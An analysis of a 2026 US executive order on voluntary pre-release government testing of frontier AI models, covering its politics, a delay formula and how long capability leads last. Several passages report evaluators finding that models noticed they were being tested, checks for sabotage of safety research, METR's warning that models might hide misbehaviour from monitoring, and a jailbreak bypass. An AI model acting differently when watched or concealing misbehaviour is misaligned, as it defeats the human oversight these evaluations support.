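# Does Safety Review Before Release Make AI Developers Lose Ground to Rivals?

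## The claim, and how 90 days became 30

In a pre-release review, a government office or an outside body tests an AI model before the public can use it, mainly for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. The reviews concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can build. Supporters want time to find the dangers, and to fix whatever a new model could attack, before everyone has it. Opponents reply that while one company waits, its rivals launch and permanently take its customers or its technical lead. A lasting loss of customers, lead or business activity to a rival because of a rule is called competitive displacement. In the spring of 2026, fear of it led President Trump to cancel the signing of one executive order and then to sign a softer one.

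### The draft and the signed order

The dispute began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that by the company's account could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies and banks, so that they could fix their own software first. Organisations like these, which get a model before the general public does, are called trusted partners. OpenAI soon did much the same with its own cyber model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

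White House officials then began to discuss a formal process. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated the strictest version. He said future models that create security risks should come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before they can be sold in the United States. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked Hassett for the idea (Kahn, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, 2026).

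The draft that emerged was far milder. Gizmodo published its full text in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Developers could choose to give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 90 days, and a separate clause ruled out any compulsory licence. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that some companies still found 90 days too long and pushed for 14.

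Trump was to sign on 21 May. About three hours before the ceremony, with some of the invited executives already in the air, the White House called it off. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to cancel. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build advanced models, and Sacks had been Trump's AI adviser until March. Musk denied the story, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Sacks's role is better supported, since several outlets described his call to the president that morning.

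The order came back within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived it, and that executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration it could not put the matter off forever. Trump approved the order on the evening of 1 June, once he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and signed it the next day. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had won the shorter window in the negotiations, while others in the room wanted the review to be compulsory.

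The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found two notable differences: the window had shrunk from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce had joined the list of officials to consult. Axios also credited Sacks and a colleague with pushing for the clause against licensing, but the draft that Trump refused to sign already contained that clause, word for word. The 60-day cut therefore accounts for nearly all of the textual difference between an order that the president thought would endanger the American lead and one that he was willing to sign.

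### What the signed text provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out the review. Agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process that measures models' ability in cyber operations, set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify as covered after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. The government has not published the finished framework.

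Under that framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the developer's secrets, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The section's last clause bars officials from reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

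Under the order, the government's access runs for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Much of the press described the window as 30 days before public release, but the public release comes after the partners get access, and the order does not limit how long the partner stage may last. If a developer hands over its model on 1 March, opens it to partners on 31 March and gives them six weeks, the public launch falls in mid-May, about ten weeks after the government first saw the model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's note to clients, warned companies that build products on frontier models about this longer wait. The order also sets no deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered.

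None of this shows that the government causes a ten-week delay. Anthropic limited Mythos to its partners for months with no order in force, and a developer can use the government's 30 days for testing it would have done anyway. The arrangement is also voluntary and 30 days is the maximum, so a developer may offer ten days or none. But the sequence of access does matter to outsiders. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that when the draft still had 90 days, one industry source asked whether a company could share its model with allied governments for their own safety tests during that time. The question is still open, but the shorter window makes it less pressing.

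American testing began before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, already had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models before release. It has between 20 and 30 full-time staff, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*, and Kahn notes that its experts do not necessarily have access to classified information. The order does not mention CAISI by name. Daniel Remler, who helped annotate the order for the think tank CNAS in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called it a mystery that the office was not at least a joint leader of the new process.

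### The case against the window, and the case for it

Sacks made his argument mostly in private. According to Politico, whose account Kahn relays, he feared that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. He also said on his podcast in May that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public.

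Aaron Poynton, an executive at the company Applied General Intelligence, put the displacement claim most directly, in the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026). He argued that a 90-day wait may look modest to officials but can be a real competitive gap in AI, because models improve and rivals learn in the meantime. His better point is that a "voluntary" review can become expected without a law. Once the government sets up a preferred path, lawyers start to ask whether skipping it creates legal risk, investors read participation as a sign of responsibility, and agencies wonder whether to buy only reviewed models. That mechanism is plausible, and it explains why a disclaimer in the text did not reassure opponents. However, Poynton gives no example of a developer that lost ground in 90 days or any other period.

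Even people who wanted the order signed conceded part of this. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accept that a developer who takes part ships later than one who does not, and that someone can sincerely think the security gain is small compared with the compounding losses from slower progress. They also worry that CAISI might not be able to review so many models, since six had come out in one recent three-month period. They still judge the order to be worth these drawbacks.

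OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the draft, according to Kahn, though they would themselves have to wait. They could have had several reasons. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council pointed out that a known procedure spares developers from inventing their own, as Anthropic had to do for Mythos (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*). Matthew Ferren expects the American companies to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later" (Ferren and Nguyen, *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*). Before any order existed, the White House had reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein's main argument is that without rules, the government still gets its way, through back channels and case by case. The effect of a review should therefore be compared with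 that informal control, not with a launch on the developer's preferred date.

The security case depends on patching. Ferren describes the order as an attempt to give defenders the new tools before attackers have them. He doubts that poorly funded operators, such as school districts and water treatment plants, can make good use of that time, because finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. Raul Brens Jr., another Atlantic Council commentator, thinks 30 days may be too short. Washington needed about two months to respond to Mythos, so he asks whether institutions with less capacity can do their part in one.

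Hassett's medicines model goes further than any of this. Its appeal is that the maker of a dangerous product would have to show that it is safe, rather than leaving the public to find out. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other figures on the president's side asked him to require testing and approval. Vivek Chilukuri, another of the CNAS commentators, argued that if companies that build the equivalent of cyber weapons may choose whether to involve the government, national security depends on the goodwill of a few firms. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the standard legal reply that requiring a licence for tools that produce speech looks like an unconstitutional restraint on speech before it occurs. The essay still favours voluntary testing and early access for defenders, which is close to what Trump signed.

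Some analysts expected the order to change little. Those at CSIS saw it as extending existing practice to more agencies, since CAISI already had agreements with developers. Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council called it "modest by design". If they are right, the order can hardly make any developer lose ground, because the companies were already opening their models to the government. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argued instead that the order was a watershed and that companies would face immense pressure to comply. Caleb Withers of CNAS named one source of such pressure: other developers had seen the Pentagon declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to make its models available for all lawful purposes.

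These two readings differ over whether a developer can refuse without consequences. The order's text permits refusal, but the government's conduct matters more, and its handling of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 that summer gave the sceptics some evidence. By July the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that the order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice.

Sacks wrote on 2 June that the final text's move to 30 days was a "game changer" because it let the companies comply "without delaying new model releases" (post reproduced in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'*, 2026). He had reason to present the outcome as a victory. Still, the best-known opponent of the draft was saying that a short enough review does not delay releases, and that the dispute is over how long a review can be before it does.

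### Three meanings of losing ground

Speakers on all sides moved between several kinds of loss as if they were one.

A developer that waits for review may lose customers to a domestic rival that does not. Frazier and Rozenshtein have this risk in mind when they compare a company that takes part with one that stays out, and deBlanc-Knowles finds it easy to imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting. The risk arises because the order makes participation voluntary, in the clause that the industry valued most. If every American developer had to wait 30 days, none would gain on another by refusing. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the process could instead turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies, in which case newcomers would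 be displaced.

Trump and Sacks spoke of the risk that China would close the gap. The American framework does not cover Chinese developers. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall it. Ferren reports that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open-weight systems. But a 30-day hold on a finished model does not stop its developer from training the next one, so the hold could narrow the technical lead only indirectly, such as through lost revenue or lost experience with users. Matt Petit of the Atlantic Council notes that Chinese companies also face review at home, where the internet regulator requires safety evaluations, a check on political content, and approval before release.

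A developer may relocate, moving its research, production or legal registration to a country with looser rules. Relocation played almost no part in the quarrel of May 2026, probably because a company that dislikes a voluntary review can decline it and stay where it is. Keeping a model in-house is also an easier way to avoid review than moving abroad. James Sanders of CNAS observes that the order covers only models that a company means to release, so it could nudge developers to keep more of their best systems for internal use.

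### The steps the claim needs

For any of these losses to follow from a review, several things have to be true one after another.

1. The review makes the launch later. A review window is the time that a rule or agreement allows, and the effective delay is the number of days by which the launch slips compared with what would have happened otherwise. A 30-day window has an effective delay of zero if the model would have spent those days in the developer's own testing.
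2. The delay uses up a head start, meaning the time between one developer's launch and a rival's launch of an equally good model. With a head start of 100 days, an effective delay of 30 leaves 70. If the rival has to wait 30 days as well, all 100 remain.
3. The shorter head start costs the developer something that it does not get back, either customers who stay with the rival or a lead in capability.
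4. Or else the developer, seeing these costs ahead, moves to escape the rule.

The public argument was weakest at the third step. Poynton goes straight from a 90-day gap to "a strategic loss in the market", and Trump went from a review to a lost lead in a single sentence. A real delay can cost a company only the sales of those weeks, which affects its accounts but hardly changes its position a year later. The fourth step does not depend on the third in the same way, because a company can leave over a cost it only expects.

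Governments can also act on expected losses. Regulatory chill is when a government weakens or drops a rule because it fears displacement, whether or not any occurs. The events of 21 May fit this description, since Trump gave the lead over China as his reason and nobody had yet lost anything. The decision may still have been right, but the shorter window is evidence of how strong the fear was, not evidence that a 90-day window would have caused losses.

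### Where a rule takes hold

Pre-release reviews of AI are recent, so much of the evidence on these steps has to come from older kinds of regulation. The conclusions we can draw from that evidence depend on each rule's trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply to a company.

Some rules apply according to where a product is made. A limit on factory smoke binds only factories in the country that sets it, so a manufacturer can avoid the limit by moving production abroad and still sell to the same customers. A review that covered only models developed in the United States would work the same way. American companies would have to wait before selling anywhere, while foreign competitors could sell without waiting, even in the American market. Displacement and relocation are both most likely under this kind of rule, so pollution control is the natural place to look for them.

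Drug rules apply where a medicine is sold. A Swiss company and an American one face the same FDA wait before they can treat American patients, and neither gains by moving its laboratories. The history of drug approval can therefore show what is lost by waiting and what a company gains by being first to market afterward. It can show little about whether developers would move abroad to escape review, because a drug company can avoid the FDA's review only by giving up American sales.

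The third trigger is the place of registration. An American company chooses which state's corporate law governs it by registering there, and it can switch states without moving any employees. Competition among the states for these registrations shows how companies behave when leaving is easy. An AI developer that had to move its staff and data centres would find leaving much harder, so it would probably leave no more readily than companies switch registration.

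Executive Order 14409 fits none of these exactly. It refers to "AI developers" without specifying where they must be. Its influence over them comes from government contracts, their agreements with CAISI, and the example of what happened to Anthropic. In practice it works most like a rule based on where a model is made, because it reaches companies that operate in the United States but not foreign models that Americans can download. A mandatory successor could instead cover models sold in the United States. Foreign companies selling to Americans would then wait as long as American ones, and the China argument would apply only to markets elsewhere and to open-weight models, which can reach users without being sold.

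## How many days a review adds to a launch

How much a review delays a launch depends on what else the developer still has to do. After training a model, developers spend days or weeks on other work before releasing it, and a review that runs during that work adds no delay.

### What happens between training and launch

The developer's own safety tests come first, and some start before training ends. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (its report on how it tested the model), Anthropic described running automated tests for biological and similar weapons risks on several snapshots (versions saved at different stages), including the final one. Tests with human experts take longer. In one, specialists had four days to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic ran such tests on an earlier snapshot and used the automated scores to check that this snapshot performed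 as well as the released model. A government tester could also start on an early snapshot, so its review could overlap with the developer's own tests.

Outside testing can also overlap with a review. METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do on their own, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) both test models for developers before launch. Several such groups can work at once if they do not need the same people.

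Then selected customers or partners get access. Before launching Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic let some customers run their own tests on it. Partners could run such tests during a government review if the rules allowed it, but Executive Order 14409 gives the government access first.

The developer also needs enough computing capacity to answer the public's requests. Engineers can prepare it during a review, and only the launch has to wait for every other step. But a company that does not know its launch date may have to leave chips idle or postpone other work.

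### The formula

Three quantities, all in days, determine the effective delay. R is the length of the review, P is the length of the other pre-launch work that can run at the same time, and Q is the wait for a decision after testing ends.

effective delay = max(0, R − P) + Q

If the review takes less time than the other work, the "max" sets the delay to zero instead of a negative number.

Suppose a developer has 21 days of other work left and gets its answer as soon as testing ends (P = 21, Q = 0). The 14-day review window that some companies asked for would add no delay. The 30-day window that Trump approved would add 9 days, and the 90-day window in the draft he refused to sign would add 69. The 90-day window is three times as long as the 30-day one but here causes more than seven times the delay. With 60 days of other work, the 30-day window would add nothing and the 90-day window would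 add 30 days.

### How long testing takes in practice

Published figures give some idea of realistic values. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect these figures up to April 2026 and spot-checked the results. The table shows the entries for 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
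| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | a one-week window |
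| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | a one-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

All of these periods would fit inside a 30-day window. If government reviewers worked at the pace of today's outside testers, a review would rarely delay a launch. But the list covers only models with published figures, and it may not be typical. For example, in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the kinds of access it had received but not how long it had them.

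The launch dates allow a rough check on P. A tester can start only when a usable version of the model exists, so the developer must have had at least as many days of work left as there were between the first outside access and the launch. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. A 30-day review that began on the same day would have added at most 2 days, and a 90-day review at most 62. AISI began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, 11 days before the launch, so the same reviews would have added at most 19 and 79 days. For Sonnet 4.5, outside access began 7 days before the launch, and the reviews would have added at most 23 and 83 days. These figures assume that the reviewers decide at once, that partner access overlaps with the review, and that the reviewers accept an early snapshot.

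A drawback of testing an early snapshot is that the public gets a slightly different model. Anthropic found that the final Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the version AISI had tested, and remarked somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage of safety research, the behaviour AISI was looking for. With Opus 4.6, AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model.

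### Complaints that the time was too short

Short tests keep launches on schedule partly because they leave questions unanswered. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. The model often said it was probably being tested, so Apollo concluded that its results would reveal little without substantial further experiments. Those would have taken significant time, and Anthropic's system card includes Apollo's statement that it would give no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The review added no days to the launch and gave no evidence for or against the model's safety.

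The blogger thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that outside testers "are given only days" even at Anthropic. CAISI had a week with Opus 4.5, including as little as two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. AISI cautioned that it had tested Opus 4.5 in only a limited set of scenarios.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, also in miclchen's list, treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. That is four calendar weeks, close to the American window and longer than any testing period in the table. With 21 days of other work running at the same time, a review of that length would add 7 days to the launch. So developers often choose between a hurried test with no delay and a fuller one that delays the launch by about a week.

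Developers can also give outside reviewers no time at all. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, which had been able to test Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had earlier paused some outside cyber tests after an incident during one of them, but eWeek left open the reason for the change. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. As recently as July, AISI had tested the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's system card for the model.

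### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, and the office has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the agency to which CAISI belongs.)

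The agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement gave no minimum or maximum length for a test.

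Because of these agreements, most large American developers would have spent a week or so with CAISI before a launch even without the order's review, so those days count toward P. The order causes a delay only if its review takes longer than those days and the company's other work. The extra time could be small if the agencies merged the two processes, but the weeks would add up if they ran one after the other.

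### Sequence, restarts and queues

In the simple example, the review overlaps with all other work, happens once and starts immediately. The next table changes one condition at a time. The other work still takes 21 days, with 7 days of tests and preparation followed by 14 days of partner access.

| Condition | Delay from a 30-day review | Delay from a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| The review overlaps with all 21 days | 9 days | 69 days |
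| Partner access must wait for the review to end | 23 days | 83 days |
| Testers find a fault on day 20, the fix takes 5 days, and the clock restarts | 34 days | 94 days |
| Testers take one model at a time, and two others are ahead | 69 days | 249 days |
| The decision comes 10 days after testing ends | 19 days | 79 days |

In the second case, only 7 days of work can overlap with the review, so P falls from 21 to 7. For the 30-day window, putting the partner stage second adds 14 days, more than the 9 days the review adds when all the work overlaps. This case is closest to Executive Order 14409, although a developer can offer fewer days or shorten the partner stage.

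A restart takes long because the full window comes on top of the days already spent and the days of repair. Testers can avoid this by checking only the repair. If that takes 5 days, they finish on day 30 and the delay stays at 9 days. Developers already work this way. OpenAI said of GPT-5.6 that when someone reports a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, it reproduces the problem, fixes it and tests again. After someone reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the fix. Some of the repair time may not be due to the review, because the developer might have found and fixed the same fault anyway.

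Skipping the second test saves time but leaves fixes unchecked. AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had to take OpenAI's word that it did. A rule could reserve a few days at the end of the review window to check fixes without restarting the full review.

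Queues could add the most delay. Frazier and Rozenshtein counted six new models in one three-month period, about one every 15 days. If each review took 30 days of one team's time, two teams could just keep up. A single team would fall further behind with every model, and the sixth would wait 75 days for its review to begin. CAISI's 20 to 30 staff might form more than two teams, but they also test models after release, and the order gives the main decision to the NSA, whose capacity for this work is not public.

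In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed that independent federally funded research centres check the government's assessments, because the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The proposal says another assessor would add time, but calls the delay manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and trained staff. In the formula, their work would lengthen R or Q unless they tested the model at the same time as the agencies.

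### A fixed deadline or an open-ended wait

A queue delays a launch only if the developer has to wait for its turn. The order's 30 days run while the government has access to the model, even if testing hasn't started. If a model sits untouched for the first 10 days, the testers have 20 left and the launch is no later. Overworked testers therefore examine models less thoroughly under a fixed deadline, but if the review is open-ended, they take longer and delay the launch.

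A developer that knows a review will end after 30 days can submit a late snapshot of the model 30 days before its intended launch and schedule other work for that time. It cannot do that when the end date is unknown. Suppose the decision is equally likely to take 0 or 60 days. The average wait is still 30 days, but the developer cannot announce a launch date, and it has to decide whether to keep computing capacity free for a launch that may be two months away.

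The rule for what happens after the deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. If the developer may then launch, Q is zero. If it must still wait for permission, the deadline is only a target, like the dates by which drug regulators aim to decide. The order allows launch after the deadline. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), nothing in it requires a company to hold back a model that evaluators have not finished testing.

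The government's informal influence can still delay a launch when the text does not require a wait. The 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 was longer than the 9 days that a full 30-day review adds in the simple example. Developers also cannot be sure when a review will start or whether it will apply. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the NSA's criteria are classified, so a company may not know in advance whether its model counts as covered. The company can ask during development, but this helps only if it gets an answer before the model is ready.

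The detailed rules might settle some of this. In July, the government was negotiating benchmarks and timelines for releases (Stan, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, 2026). It finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether a fix restarts the review period, or what happens when several models are submitted at once.

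### What continues during a review

A review before release delays the public launch but does not stop the company from using the model itself. Before Opus 4.5 came out, half of the 18 employees Anthropic surveyed said it had at least doubled their productivity. OpenAI was also monitoring internal use of its models, and shared incidents from that monitoring with METR for the report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

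Work on the next model continues during a review, and researchers can use the finished model to write code and run experiments while the government examines it. The review takes some staff time, since someone has to prepare special versions of the model, answer the testers' questions and fix the problems they find, but a 30-day delay sets research back by less than 30 days. The value of the lost weeks on the market depends on how soon a rival can launch something as good.

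Internal use also limits what a review can protect against. METR warned in its GPT-5 report that some of the most serious risks can arise before a company releases a model. In discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring. METR wrote that testers cannot check for this in an ordinary pre-release evaluation because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems".

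## How long a lead in AI lasts, and what a delay takes from it

A nine-day delay hardly matters to a developer a year ahead of its rivals, but it takes most of a two-week lead. The effect of a review therefore depends on how long leads in AI last.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, covers all the large developers in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, or one point every 26 days. At that rate, a 30-day delay equals about 1.2 points of progress.

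Leads have become much shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for 352 days, until February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders between then and June 2026. None led for 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. A 90-day delay would have used up about a quarter of GPT-4's time at the top, but it is longer than most recent models have spent there.

### Who led, and for how long

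The seven-week figure overstates how fast rivals catch up, because companies often beat their own records. The table lists the models that have set a record on the index since October 2025, based on scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column gives each model's head start, the number of days until another company launched a model that scored at least as high.

| Launch | Model | Score | Days at the top | Head start in days (who matched it) |
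|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.3 | 42 | 42 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.1 | 23 | 23 (GPT-5.2) |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.1 | 56 | 126 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 156.2 | 28 | 112 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 158.6 | 49 | 96 (Claude Fable 5) |
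| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 | 47 | 47 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.5 | at least 84 | at least 84 |

OpenAI replaced its own record-holder three times in a row, so it held first place for 180 consecutive days, from December to June. The six completed head starts lasted a median of about ten weeks, while the same models held first place for a median of just over six weeks. Fable 5's figure overstates its lead, because customers could not use the model for part of that time. Anthropic withdrew it in June after an order from the Commerce Department. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also came within 1.4 points of it after 30 days.

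Small differences in score can change the length of a head start a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 56 days after GPT-5.2 Pro and scored 0.1 points less. If it had scored 0.1 points more, GPT-5.2 Pro's head start would have been 56 days instead of 126. Old scores also change when new results arrive. In figures that Epoch AI published in May with a comparison of open and closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, launched on 19 February, scored higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which would have ended OpenAI's run after ten weeks. By September, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was 1.6 points below GPT-5.3 Codex's.

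The margin of error on a top score is about three points either way, which equals 11 weeks of progress. The index can distinguish a six-month lead from a one-month lead, but it cannot detect a single 30-day delay.

Those scores stop in August. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September, and in November it released its GPT-6.2 models and Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, reported that GPT-6.2 put OpenAI second on its index and that Neon scored slightly higher than Google's previous model. Leads are also getting harder to measure, because a test cannot show how far ahead a model is once the model gets full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 100% on a test of software exploitation.

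### How far the others trail

For launches that did not set a record, the next table shows how many days earlier another model had first scored as high.

| Launch | Model | Developer | Score | Days behind (first model at that level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 150.0 | 109 (GPT-5) |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.0 | 56 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
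| 17 February 2026 | Grok 4.20 | xAI | 152.1 | 91 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 154.6 | 70 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | 152.6 | 141 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot, China | 151.0 | 153 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 149.2 | 260 (GPT-5) |
| 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba, China | 153.6 | 159 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
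| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 157.7 | 84 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | 152.0 | 210 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 157.3 | 133 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| 2 August 2026 | Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba, China | 156.4 | 150 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 155.2 | 181 (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | xAI | 156.2 | 188 (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
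| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 157.1 | 161 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

By August 2026, the public argument's picture of a group of American companies some way ahead of China was out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic were close together at the top of the index, and next came Moonshot, a Beijing start-up whose Kimi K3 scored slightly above the best models from Google, xAI and Meta. Google may have had stronger models in reserve, since all its summer entries came from its smaller Flash line.

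### Why estimates of the Chinese lag disagree

Published estimates of the gap between the best American and the best Chinese models range from a couple of weeks to eight months. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones. It reports a gap of four months, compared with three the previous autumn.

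CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated ability using 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and chose the tests before seeing any results. DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

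Much of the difference between "four months" and "eight months" comes from the choice of Chinese model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight and a half months (260 days) behind on Epoch AI's scores, which is close to CAISI's result. But Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, was only five months behind.

The choice of tests matters just as much. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were two months old. V4 scored 97% on a public mathematics test, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private. Developers can tune models to public tests, and Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers seem to do so more aggressively, so its index may understate their lag. American scores can also mislead. Research by the software company Cursor, cited in the newsletter China AI Dispatch (2026),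 found that Claude Opus 4.8's score on a coding test fell from 87% to 73% when it could no longer look up the published fixes.

Two respectable indices can give very different estimates of how far a model lags the frontier. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Fable 5 was then 37 days old, so by that ranking the lag was 37 days. Epoch AI's scores give a lag of 133 days. The two indices differed even more on GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis placed it between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both less than eight weeks old, but it trailed by 210 days on Epoch AI's index.

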